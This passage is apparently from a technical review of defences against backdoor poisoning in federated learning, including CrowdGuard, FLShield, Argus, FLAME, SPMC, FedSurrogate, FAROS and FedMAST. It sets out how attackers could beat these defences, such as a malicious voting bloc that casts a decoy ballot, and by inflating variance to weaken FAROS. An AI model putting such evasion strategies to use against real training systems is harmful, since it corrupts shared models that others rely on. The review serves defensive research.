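For example, suppose 11 honest models have the integer values from −5 to 5, and nine poisoned ones have those from 40 to 48. The median is 4.5. The ten models below it are at most 9.5 away, but nine of the ten above it are at least 35.5 away. The tests raise an alarm, and the enclave rejects the nine poisoned models as the smaller cluster. The other 11 are spread evenly around their new median of 0, so pruning stops.

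Repetition helps when malicious clients attack in different ways. In one experiment, half of them planted one backdoor and half planted another. In a second, one group poisoned 10% of its data and the other poisoned 30%. CrowdGuard found every poisoned model in both experiments.

### How the server combines the ballots

The simplest way to combine ballots is a majority vote on each model. With 11 honest and nine malicious clients, one honest client's mistake can let a poisoned model through. If the malicious clients accept every model and one honest client overlooks a poisoned one, the vote on that model is ten to ten and the server doesn't reject it.

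CrowdGuard instead compares whole ballots in two stages. The server first sorts the ballots into two clusters and discards the smaller one, which should remove clearly dishonest ballots. It then groups the remaining ballots with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points within a set radius, and adopts the ballot of the largest group. Because the radius is 0.5 and ballots that differ in even one entry are at least 1 apart, DBSCAN groups only identical ballots, so the server adopts the most common remaining ballot.

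Rieger and colleagues tested this by altering some of the ballots from their main experiment. When the malicious clients accepted every model and two honest clients each overlooked a poisoned one, a majority vote caught seven of the nine poisoned models. DBSCAN alone caught none, because the nine honest clients with correct ballots did not outnumber the nine malicious ones. The two stages together caught all nine, as they did in the other four scenarios.

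These scenarios leave out malicious clients who vote almost honestly. Suppose clients A to F are honest and G to J are malicious. G poisons its model, while H, I and J train normally but vote to help G. Each ballot below lists a client's votes on the models of A to J, in that order, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

| Voters | Ballot | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1111110111 | Rejects only G, which is correct |
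| C | 0111110111 | Rejects G, and A by mistake |
| D | 1011110111 | Rejects G, and B by mistake |
| E | 1101110111 | Rejects G, and C by mistake |
| F | 1110110111 | Rejects G, and D by mistake |
| G, H, I | 1111111111 | Accepts everything |
| J | 0000001001 | Accepts only G and J |

J's ballot is a decoy that differs from every other ballot in at least eight entries, while no two of the others differ in more than two. The first stage therefore puts J alone in the smaller cluster and discards its ballot. In the second stage, G, H and I form a group of three, A and B form a group of two, and each of the others is in a group of its own. The server adopts the ballot that accepts every model, including the poisoned one. A majority vote would have been right about all ten models, since six of the ten voters reject G and no other model has more than two votes against it.

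Scattered errors by honest clients can therefore let a malicious bloc win, and larger rounds make this easier. With 20 clients, nine of them malicious, the attackers could cast one decoy ballot and eight identical ones. Each honest client judges 19 other models. If it misjudges 2.4% of them, on average only about seven of the 11 honest ballots will be entirely correct, fewer than the attackers' eight identical ballots. The bloc would then win even if every honest client rejected the poisoned model, so that model wouldn't have to be inconspicuous.

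Rieger and colleagues report that honest clients rarely vote wrongly, and the attack fails if enough of them return the same correct ballot. It also fails if honest clients make identical mistakes, because their ballots still form one group. But the outlier rules could produce some errors that differ between clients. If honest values follow a bell curve, the usual boxplot rule flags about 0.7% of them, so it would flag at least one of 20 honest models in roughly 13% of checks.

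### Detection results

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, all of which trained and voted. Nine of the clients (45%) were malicious. Each client held images of a single class, so only two clients had images of any given class. The attackers planted a semantic backdoor with constrain-and-scale, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method for keeping a poisoned model close to the global one. CrowdGuard rejected all nine poisoned models and no honest ones.

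The comparison below covers one round. Auror is an older defence that clusters the updates once and discards the smaller group.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 61.5% |
| Differential privacy | 80% | 50.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues' client testing | 100% | 61.2% |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 10.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
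| Auror | 80% | 68.4% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% |

A main-task accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. FoolsGold rejected ten of the 11 honest models, presumably because two clients with the same single class look like sybils. The extreme data split puts defences that compare updates at an unusual disadvantage. The backdoor accuracies are all 0, 80 or 100%, which suggests that the test used only a few trigger images.

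CrowdGuard's detection was also perfect in dozens of variations. Rieger and colleagues changed the data split, the type of backdoor, the share of poisoned data and the weight the attacker gave to concealment. They tried one to nine malicious clients among 20, and up to 49 among 100. In a test with no attackers, CrowdGuard rejected none of the 20 clients, 40% of whom had the same main class.

The attacker adapted either by keeping its model's weights close to the global model's or by first training an honest model and then trying to imitate that model's hidden-layer outputs. Rieger and colleagues used the first method in their main experiment because it was harder to detect. They argue that an attacker can't fully imitate honest behaviour because it doesn't have the other clients' data. As with BaFFLe, this argument is weaker when clients hold similar data.

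Detection was perfect except in round zero, when training started from random weights. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table gives a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%. Because the paper counts a correctly rejected poisoned model as a true positive, these figures would mean that CrowdGuard rejected every model. That is impossible under the published rules, because the winning ballot comes from one of the clients and every client accepts its own model. The text is therefore probably right, and the table seems to have the two classes reversed in that row. The same reversal would not show in the other rows, where both rates are 100%.

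CrowdGuard accepted the poisoned models in round zero, but backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%, and CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model from the next round onwards.

### The comparison with BaFFLe

Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe separately because it needs a history of clean models. They gave it 30 clean rounds, starting at round 100, and then attacked with constrain-and-scale. Backdoor accuracy reached 80% with BaFFLe and 0% with CrowdGuard. The researchers attribute the difference to the hidden layers, which BaFFLe does not examine.

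Rieger and colleagues may also have switched BaFFLe on too early, since Andreina and colleagues waited about 500 rounds when training from scratch. *CrowdGuard* doesn't report the quorum or the look-back window, which strongly affects BaFFLe's results.

The number of attackers may have mattered too. If nine of 20 voters were malicious, as in the main experiment, BaFFLe's quorum would work only if fewer than one in 11 honest voters erred. If each client also held a single class, only two of the 20 would have had any car images that could reveal a backdoor affecting cars. The result shows that BaFFLe can fail badly against this attack, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of inspecting hidden layers.

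*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) provides clearer evidence about final predictions. Its clients also compare models class by class. Under a distributed backdoor attack, changes in loss separated poisoned models from honest ones, but changes in accuracy on the same models did not. Loss also reflects how confident a model is, so it can reveal a disturbance even when the predicted labels stay the same. A more sensitive measure of the final output may therefore provide some of the benefit that Rieger and colleagues attribute to hidden layers.

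### Does CrowdGuard avoid dataset-dependent limits?

Rieger and colleagues describe CrowdGuard as independent of the dataset because it relies on statistical tests instead of thresholds found by experiment. However, it still uses fixed choices for the significance level (0.01), the two outlier rules, the cap on pruning and the DBSCAN radius.

The same constants worked on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, across many attacks and data splits, which is better evidence than there is for BaFFLe's window. But both datasets consist of small images in ten classes, and the published experiments didn't vary the constants, so they don't show how far the constants could change before the defence stopped working.

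The effect of the constants also depends on the number of clients. Among ten models, the three-standard-deviation rule can never raise an alarm. With nine or fewer, the test that compares whole distributions can't reach the 0.01 level either. Even if all five values on one side were larger than the four on the other, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 0.016. The other checks must therefore have made the detections in the ten-client experiments, at least once pruning had begun.

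The paper contradicts itself about the effect of lowering the significance level. A footnote gives fewer false positives as a reason for choosing 0.01 over the more common 0.05, but according to the discussion section, a lower level causes more honest models to be rejected. The footnote is right, because a lower level requires stronger evidence before the enclave rejects anything, which reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing an attack.

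Rieger and colleagues added the cap as a "fine-tuning step" after seeing obvious false positives in a few experiments. It limits pruning to about half the models. With 20 clients the limit is nine, which is also the number of poisoned models in the main experiment. The cap could therefore have protected honest models in that experiment, but it can't explain the equally good results with only one or two attackers.

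CrowdGuard needs no estimate of the number of attackers. It does require an honest majority in each round, and enough honest clients must vote the same way to outnumber any other bloc. It therefore does well on the first two tests of hyperparameter independence, with the reservations above.

The third test is unresolved. Rieger and colleagues lowered the malicious clients' learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, but kept the honest clients' rate at 0.01 and had them train for ten local epochs. Changing the honest clients' rate would change how far all the hidden layers move. Dividing by the client's own movement should remove some of this effect, but the experiments don't show how much.

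### Hardware and institutions

CrowdGuard's main practical requirement is a suitable enclave on the server and on every validating client. Rieger and colleagues designed it mainly for cross-silo learning, in which a few institutions, such as hospitals, train a model together on powerful computers. They planned to add it to OpenFL, an open-source framework for such training. Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL* describes a similar setup in which each institution votes on the training plan and loads its private data into an enclave on an Intel processor.

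Many phones have protected hardware, but manufacturers restrict which programs can use it. If some clients have no usable enclave, the server can ask a subset of clients to validate the models. However, an honest majority among all clients then no longer guarantees an honest majority among those who vote.

Checking 20 models in an enclave took 29.5 seconds on average. Running the models on the client's images took 19.7 seconds, calculating the metric 5.5 and receiving the models 4.0. The same check took 18.1 seconds outside the enclave and 12.8 with a graphics processor. The paper's discussion gives the enclave time as 25.5 seconds, but the steps add up to 29.4, so 29.5 is probably correct.

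This overhead is small for a hospital, but it grows quickly with the number of clients. Each client checks every other client's model, so 20 clients exchange 380 models per round and 100 clients exchange 9,900. At the measured speed, each of the 100 clients would need about two and a half minutes to check the other 99 models. The tests ran on a server with 128 GB of protected memory, far more than a phone has.

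Participants must also trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves through side channels, such as patterns in how a program uses memory. Rieger and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model and note that known ones extract less than 100 bytes per second. At that rate, copying a 10 MB model would take more than a day, but a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes and could leak in under a second. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the right key could impersonate an enclave or read models in transit.

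### FLShield blends models before showing them to clients

Kabir and colleagues' FLShield does not need enclaves because it never sends clients an individual model. The server mixes each update with similar ones and sends the blend to validating clients, then uses their evaluations to decide which of the original updates to keep.

For client $i$, the blended model is

$$E_i = G^t + (1-\tau)\,U_i + \tau\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,U_j}{\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\max\{0,\cos(U_i,U_j)\}}{\lVert U_j\rVert} .$$

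The constant $\tau$ is 0.75, so a client's own update makes up a quarter of its blend. If two other updates have equal norms and cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the client's own, they contribute 56% and 19% of the blend. Updates that point in the opposite direction contribute nothing. In a second version, meant for larger systems, the server sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster.

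Each validating client calculates how much a blend lowers the loss on each class, compared with the current global model. The server discards reports that look like outliers, averages the rest and scores each blend by its worst class. For example, a blend that improves nine classes by 0.02 each and makes one worse by 0.30 scores −0.30, although its average change is −0.012. The server keeps the original updates that went into the best-scoring half of the blends, clips them and averages them.

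Blending is necessary for accuracy as well as privacy. When clients tested individual updates, with $\tau=0$, the defence failed because a model trained on one client's data often does poorly on another's. But blends also contain traces of malicious updates. When the server averaged the accepted blends, a malicious contribution of 8.6% raised backdoor accuracy to 51%, compared with 0.4% when it averaged the original updates.

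With 40% of clients malicious, a distributed backdoor attack achieved 66% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a defence and less than 2% with either version of FLShield. The accuracy of a semantic backdoor fell from 100% to 0%. Against an attack that uses unusual images, backdoor accuracy with FLShield was 8–9%, about the same as with perfect removal of the malicious updates. The blend-by-blend version did less well against a distributed backdoor in a dataset of loan records.

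Kabir and colleagues also tested malicious validators who knew the defence and adjusted their reports to look honest while promoting poisoned blends. Across two versions of this attack, the share of malicious updates caught fell at worst from 100% to 90%, and backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.7% to 2.5%. The defence needed its outlier check on reports, because without it malicious validators supporting a label-flipping attack reduced the share caught to 10%.

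The rule of keeping half the blends follows from the assumption of an honest majority, so the server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers. But in the blend-by-blend version, the rule discards honest updates even when the ranking is perfect. It excludes about a sixth of them when 40% of clients are malicious, and half when there are no attackers. Kabir and colleagues chose the value of the other main constant, $\tau$, because it gave perfect detection in their experiments.

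*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later server-side defence, describes FLShield as sensitive to differences between honest clients' data. In Kabir and colleagues' own tests with non-IID clothing images, FLShield performed nearly as well as perfect filtering, but these tests used a label-flipping attack and milder data splits than CrowdGuard's. In one of the two splits, half of each client's images came from a single class and the rest from the other nine.

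In the basic design, blending hides individual updates from the clients but not from the server. Kabir and colleagues propose two-party computation, a cryptographic technique, for cases where the server's operator might examine the updates for private information. They also tried to reconstruct training images from the blends with a strong published attack, but got only unrecognisable pictures.

### Neighbours compare the triggers they find

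In decentralised learning there is no server to distribute models or count votes. Each participant, or node, trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages what it receives, so a backdoor can spread through the whole network. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) placed one attacker among 16 nodes, and average backdoor accuracy at the honest nodes rose above 60%. Even when honest nodes rejected 75% of the attacker's updates, backdoor accuracy reached 34%.

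Their defence, Argus, relies on an attacker sending the same model to several neighbours. Like a client in FLIP, each node first searches for a small trigger that makes a received model predict a particular class. The search uses at most one image per class. If the best trigger works on more than half the images, the node treats the model as suspicious and requests the triggers that the sender's other neighbours found in it. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar trigger.

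Agreement between neighbours helps distinguish real triggers from false ones. When a backdoor is real, different nodes find roughly the same patch of pixels. A false alarm usually results from unusual honest data, and the "trigger" is then a scattered pattern that depends on the images used in the search. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, nodes rejected 82% of all updates when they acted on their own suspicions and 14% when they asked their neighbours first.

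Repeated confirmed rejections lead a node to ignore the sender permanently. With two attackers among 16 nodes, each connected to three others, the results were:

| Data | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Multi-Krum | Argus | Main-task accuracy, perfect filtering | Main-task accuracy, Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately non-IID | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
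| FEMNIST | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9% | 0% | 0% | 48.2% | 43.3% |

The attackers knew the protocol, vouched for each other and tried to incriminate honest nodes by reporting random triggers. In a further test, they moved the trigger to a new position each round to make it harder for neighbours to agree. Moving the trigger weakened the attack to 49.7% without a defence, and Argus reduced it to 1.7%. Like FLIP, Argus isn't designed for semantic backdoors.

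Argus depends on honest nodes to confirm a suspected backdoor. When Biswas and colleagues arranged 16 nodes in a ring with two attackers side by side, the honest node on either side of the pair had no honest neighbour that could confirm it. Backdoor accuracy was 48.5% at these two nodes, against an average of 5.7% at the other honest nodes.

The number of confirmations required should therefore exceed the number of attackers expected among a node's neighbours, so that attackers can't incriminate an honest node, but there must be enough honest neighbours to provide the confirmations. This means Argus needs an estimate of the number of attackers, unlike CrowdGuard and FLShield. In a fully connected network of eight nodes with four attackers, Biswas and colleagues required three confirmations. Argus then recognised only 16% of malicious updates, and backdoor accuracy was 26%.

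The trigger search also takes much longer than CrowdGuard's check of a few models would, because each node has to repeat the search for every possible target class. It made rounds 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, and nine times as long on TinyImageNet, which has 200.

Argus depends less on tuning when it decides whether two triggers are similar. Before training starts, a node simulates 10,000 pairs of random, blurred patterns and measures the similarity of each pair. It sets the threshold at the level that only 1% of the pairs exceed. The node needs to know the image size and the type of network, but it needs no training data or example of an attack. The thresholds were 0.42 for CIFAR-10, 0.51 for FEMNIST and 0.15 for TinyImageNet, so a single fixed value would not have suited all three.

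The simulation has its own constants, including the amount of blur and the 1% level. Biswas and colleagues report that moderate errors in the threshold do little harm, but their CIFAR-10 results support this only for errors that set it too high. Raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.57 increased backdoor accuracy from 2.9% to 5.7% and slightly improved main-task accuracy. Lowering it by the same amount reduced main-task accuracy from 54.2% to 44.1%, because nodes rejected many more honest updates.

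## Defences that set their thresholds from the clients' own updates, 2022–2026

Argus calculates its similarity threshold once, before training. Other defences recalculate their limits in every round from the clients' updates. For example, a clipping bound equal to the median length of the round's updates rises and falls with their lengths. The choice of the median is still fixed, but it is more likely to suit a new dataset than a fixed length is.

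### FLAME clusters, clips and adds noise

In *FLAME* (2022), Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues combined three steps. Rieger later led the work on CrowdGuard.

FLAME's server first measures the cosine distance between every pair of clients' submissions and groups them with HDBSCAN, a density-clustering algorithm. Unlike CrowdGuard's DBSCAN, HDBSCAN needs no set radius, because it considers every radius and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of radii. It does need a minimum cluster size, which FLAME sets at just over half the clients. Only one cluster can be that large, and the server rejects every client outside it.

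The server then clips the remaining updates to the median norm, averages them and adds Gaussian noise to each weight:

$$S_t = \operatorname{median}\big(\lVert U_1\rVert,\dots,\lVert U_n\rVert\big), \qquad \sigma_t = \lambda S_t .$$

Attackers can shift the median only within limits. Suppose six honest updates have norms of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, and four malicious ones have norms of 10. The median of all ten is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the honest updates alone. A bound set at the median stays at 1.9 however large the malicious norms become.

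The noise adapts less well, because the same noise constant $\lambda$ adds more noise relative to the bound in a larger model. For a model with $d$ weights, the total length of the noise is about $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ times the bound. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, ran FLAME with $\lambda = 0.001$. This makes the noise about half the bound for their small network of 270,000 weights, but it would be more than three times the bound for a standard ResNet-18 with 11 million weights.

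### How FLAME holds up

Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four malicious clients among 20. Backdoor accuracy never exceeded 2.2%, but FLAME also rejected 31–32% of honest updates in every test. That rate hardly changed between MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-100's 100 classes. FLAME's minimum cluster size is a simpler explanation than the one the researchers give, which is that clients' data differ. With 20 clients, the smallest allowed cluster is 11. If FLAME keeps exactly 11 of the 16 honest clients, it rejects the other five, or 31%, regardless of how their data differ.

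FLAME also lowered main-task accuracy on IID data, from 92.2% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.1% to 59.6% on CIFAR-100. The noise FLAME adds might have caused these losses, since differences between clients' data could not have. The losses were larger on non-IID data, at 6.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13.0 on CIFAR-100.

FLAME failed in a test with fewer clients and a larger malicious share. Subramanian and colleagues drew ten clients per round on CIFAR-10, four of them malicious, and used the distributed backdoor attack. Backdoor accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 2.1% for the same type of attack in Abacha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. With ten clients, FLAME's minimum cluster size is six, which is also the number of honest clients. If a single honest client has unusual data, a cluster can only reach six by including an attacker, so the honest clients must all resemble one another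 as well as form a majority.

*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised learning, ranks FLAME as one of the two most consistent defences it covers, but backdoor accuracy under FLAME still averaged 34% across all attacks, datasets and data splits.

### FLVoogd divides the work between servers and clients

FLVoogd, which Tian, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, also looks for a dense majority but gives clients a task of their own. The servers run DBSCAN through secure two-party computation, which lets them group the updates without reading them. DBSCAN's settings are chosen automatically. One general way to do this is to assume that most clients are honest and find the smallest radius within which some update has more than half of the others. The radius then depends on the distances between that round's updates, but the requirement of more than half is fixed.

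Each client keeps two models and tests them on its own data. The result determines how strongly the client pulls its local model towards the global one. This mainly serves personalisation, because it lets a client with unusual data keep a model that suits it. The servers still filter out malicious updates by clustering, which depends on honest clients being similar enough to form a group.

### SPMC compares each client with all the others

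He, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented SPMC (self-purifying federated backdoor defence via margin contribution) at the machine-learning conference ICML. The server weights each client by how well it agrees with the rest, instead of sorting clients into accepted and rejected groups. For each client, the server combines everyone else's contributions into a "marginal coalition model" and measures the cosine similarity between the client and this coalition. Clients that agree with their coalition gain influence, while those that deviate lose some or all of it.

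The comparison can be written for updates, with equal shares and the simplest weighting that fits this description:

$$M_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} U_j, \qquad c_i = \cos(U_i, M_{-i}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\max(0,c_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)} .$$

As an illustration, take a model with two weights and three clients:

| Client | Update | Average of the other two | Cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
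| A, honest | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.80 | 72% |
| B, honest | (4, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 28% |
| C, malicious | (−2, 4) | (4, 1) | −0.22 | 0% |

Plain averaging would move the model by (2, 2). The weighted average moves it by (4, 1.4) and includes nothing from C. But B also loses influence, because the attacker's update makes up half of the coalition B has to match.

He and colleagues describe comparing local and coalition models, whereas the example compares updates. Local models start the round from the same model, so the cosine similarity between whole models is normally very close to 1. If an update is at right angles to the model and 2% as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new models is 0.9998. A rule that compares whole models must magnify these small differences for them to affect the weights.

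The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. According to the paper's lay summary, the weighting works without predefined thresholds.

SPMC also has each client check, during local training, whether its gradient deviates significantly from the direction in which the coalition model is moving. If it does, the client projects the gradient before taking the step. A standard projection removes the part that points against the coalition's direction. For example, if that direction is (1, 0), a step of (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3).

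He and colleagues call this self-purification, because it is meant to correct a client whose data contains poisoned examples. It could help if an attacker has tampered with a client's data but the client still runs the correct software. An attacker who controls the training can skip the projection. If an honest client has rare data, the projection could also remove something worth learning.

He and colleagues report strong protection on standard image datasets with no loss of accuracy on the main task, even when a large share of clients is malicious.

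### Do varied honest clients weaken SPMC?

Abacha and colleagues object that SPMC's consistency test gets worse when honest clients hold different kinds of data. A malicious client then only has to agree with a large enough group. This could happen in the example if two of the updates changed. A still sends (4, 2), but B, an honest client with very different data, sends (2, −4), and the malicious client C sends (2, 4). Their cosines are 0.89, −0.32 and 0.14, so the server excludes B and gives C 14% of the weight.

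There is good evidence that non-IID data weakens defences that expect honest updates to be similar. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, argue that honest clients form a dense group only when their data is IID. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, note that natural differences between honest updates easily disturb pairwise cosine similarities. In *BackDFL*, the defences that relied on similar or tightly clustered updates lost the most protection when the data became non-IID.

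The evidence about SPMC is less clear. Abacha and colleagues tested it against a centralised backdoor, the distributed attack and Neurotoxin, with 20% of clients malicious. The figures below are backdoor accuracies averaged over the three attacks. FedSurrogate is their own defence.

| Data | No defence | SPMC | FLAME | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-IID | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
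| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 97.1% | 98.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 81.9% | 79.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 72.7% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 76.6% | 72.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 72.8% | 67.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

SPMC did little better than no defence. It did about as badly on IID data as on non-IID data, so variety among honest clients can't be the main reason it failed in these tests.

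SPMC's detection rates suggest that it did not run correctly. In all nine combinations of three datasets and three attacks, it flagged exactly 1.0% of malicious updates and 7.2% of honest ones. The rates would be unlikely to match in every case if SPMC were responding to the data. Over 100 rounds, it would produce these rates by flagging all 20 clients in one round and a single honest client in each of the other 99.

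Abacha and colleagues also describe SPMC as a way of reweighting updates and do not mention its client-side projection. Their results cast doubt on SPMC's published claims, but settling the matter would require a test that confirms both parts are working.

### FedSurrogate looks at a few layers and repairs what it rejects

FedSurrogate is designed to avoid FLAME's high rate of false rejections. The server measures the average cosine distance between clients' updates in each layer. It then clusters the clients using only the five layers where their updates differ most, because a backdoor often affects only a few layers and including the rest would make it harder to detect. The largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted group.

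A further check can move clients in either direction. The server scores how each client's later layers line up with the average update and keeps a running average of the score over the rounds. It removes outliers from the trusted group and readmits suspects whose score is at or below

$$\varepsilon = \min\big(\zeta,\ \operatorname{median}\{s_j : j \text{ is a suspect}\}\big).$$

The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, which contradicts the algorithm's rule of readmitting clients with low scores.

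If a client remains under suspicion, the server replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and includes the repaired model at a weight of 0.3. The client's other layers can still contribute what it has learned.

The cutoff adapts to each round, but it works best at a certain share of attackers. Suppose the first step keeps the minimum of 11 clients out of 20. With four attackers, the nine suspects are five honest clients and four malicious ones. A median cutoff can readmit five of the nine, which matches the number of honest suspects. With no attackers, it still leaves out four honest clients. With seven attackers, only two of the nine suspects are honest, and the median alone could readmit three malicious clients.

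The cap $\zeta$ has to prevent this, and Abacha and colleagues chose its value by testing five settings on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 cut false rejections from 24.7% to 3.7%, but the server began to miss more attackers at 0.5. They could choose this way only because they knew which clients were malicious.

In the main non-IID experiments, FedSurrogate kept backdoor accuracy at or below 2.1% and rejected 1–9% of honest updates. On average, main-task accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of undefended training. Attackers who imitated honest updates layer by layer achieved at most 2.5% backdoor accuracy.

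An honest majority is not always enough to prevent a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but rose to 15% with 40% malicious and to 75% with 45%. With nine attackers among 20 clients (45%), all 11 honest clients have to fall into one cluster, which FLAME also requires.

### FAROS adjusts how strongly it magnifies differences

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAROS* that a fixed defence parameter can become a single point of failure, because an attacker can change strategy while the parameter stays the same. Their defence builds on Scope, an earlier defence that exposes hidden differences between updates. Scope normalises each update and raises each entry's absolute value to a fixed power $\varphi$, keeping its sign. With $\varphi=2$, entries of 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.64 and 0.01, so the larger is 64 times the smaller instead of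 eight times.

A high power helps to reveal a subtle attack but also exaggerates honest differences. FAROS therefore chooses the power in each round. The server measures each update's cosine distance from the average and calculates the variance $D_t$ of those distances. It then sets

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t} .$$

The power is close to its maximum when the updates are all about equally far from the average, and it falls towards 1 when the distances vary widely. A power of 1 leaves the entries unchanged.

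This formula replaces one constant with two, and $\kappa$ has to be scaled to the typical variance. Suppose $\varphi_{\max}=3$ and the distances in an ordinary round have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the variance $D_t$ is 0.0025. With $\kappa=1$, the power is 2.995, and a variance 20 times as large lowers it only to 2.90. With $\kappa=100$, the same increase lowers it from 2.56 to 1.01.

An attacker could exploit that sensitivity. If one malicious client among 20 sent an update about 1.0 farther from the average than the rest, the variance would rise to roughly 0.05, and at $\kappa=100$ the magnification would almost disappear. The server would reject that update, but a second malicious client with a subtle backdoor would face a weaker check. Hu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

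FAROS also changes how the server finds the honest group. Scope expands a cluster around a single update, so a bad starting point can lead to the wrong cluster. FAROS takes the $l$ updates with the smallest total distance to all the others, averages them and keeps the $m$ updates closest to that average. A familiar problem is that $m$ is fixed, so the server discards the same number of clients whether or not there is an attack.

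The experiments used 200 clients, 20 per round, with non-IID data ($\alpha=0.4$). The paper assumes that most clients in each round are honest, but doesn't state what share were malicious. It takes the attack settings it doesn't list from Scope. The edge-case attack in the table poisons rare kinds of input and keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the global model.

| Attack | Data | No defence | Multi-Krum | Scope | FAROS |
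|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 13.9% | 26.8% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Model replacement | Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 35.9% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Edge-case | Handwritten digits | 88.4% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 3.8% |

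All figures are backdoor accuracies from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives different values for some of them. For the edge-case attack on digits, the values in the text are 6.12% for Scope and 5.78% for FAROS. If the text is correct, most of the largest improvement disappears.

The most informative experiment tested the parts of FAROS separately on CIFAR-10. Under the edge-case attack, Scope's backdoor accuracy was 6.0%. Adding only the adaptive power raised it to 8.2%, and adding only the new starting point raised it to 6.9%. Adding both lowered it to 4.4%, or 5.4% according to the paper's text. The adaptive power therefore did not help by itself, and the combined gain is small enough that repeated runs would be needed to confirm it.

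### FedMAST combines several signals

An attacker who knows that a server compares the directions of updates can align its own update with honest ones, but this may disturb the update's other properties. Subramanian and colleagues designed FedMAST so that the server checks 22 features of each update together, including its length, its direction and how its changes are distributed across layers.

FedMAST judges most of its scores against the median $m$ of the round and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from $m$:

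$$\theta = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. Unlike a standard deviation, the MAD barely changes when one value is extreme. Suppose nine clients have scores from 10 to 18 and a tenth has 60. The median is 14.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the threshold is 25.6 and the tenth client exceeds it. A limit of three standard deviations above the mean would be 62.9, so the client would pass.

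Three scores can lead to an ordinary rejection:

- The round score measures how unusual an update's features are compared with those of the other clients in the same round.
- The squeeze score combines pairs of features, such as distance from past updates and the amount of change in a late layer. If both are 2.5 robust deviations from the median, the pair scores 3.5, so two moderate deviations count as a larger one.
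- The history score compares the update with updates that the server accepted earlier.

The server normally rejects an update when at least two of the three exceed their thresholds. A separate signal, spectral drift, tracks whether a client's changes are spread over more independent directions than other clients' changes. The server keeps a running average of this signed score, so an honest client's random deviations tend to cancel over time, while a steady bias remains. If a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each weight across the accepted updates instead of the average.

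Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and mildly non-IID data ($\alpha=0.9$). The table includes three newer attacks. BC-Layers poisons only the layers that a backdoor depends on, LGA aligns each layer of a malicious update with the directions of honest updates, and 3DFed coordinates several attackers and uses decoys.

| Attack | Malicious clients out of 10 | Compared defence | Its backdoor accuracy | FedMAST | Honest updates FedMAST rejected |
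|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 1 | Trimmed mean | 85.7% | 2.6% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | Multi-Krum | 99.97% | 1.0% | 15.4% |
| LGA | 3 | FLAME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 23.8% |
| Distributed backdoor | 4 | FLAME | 89.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
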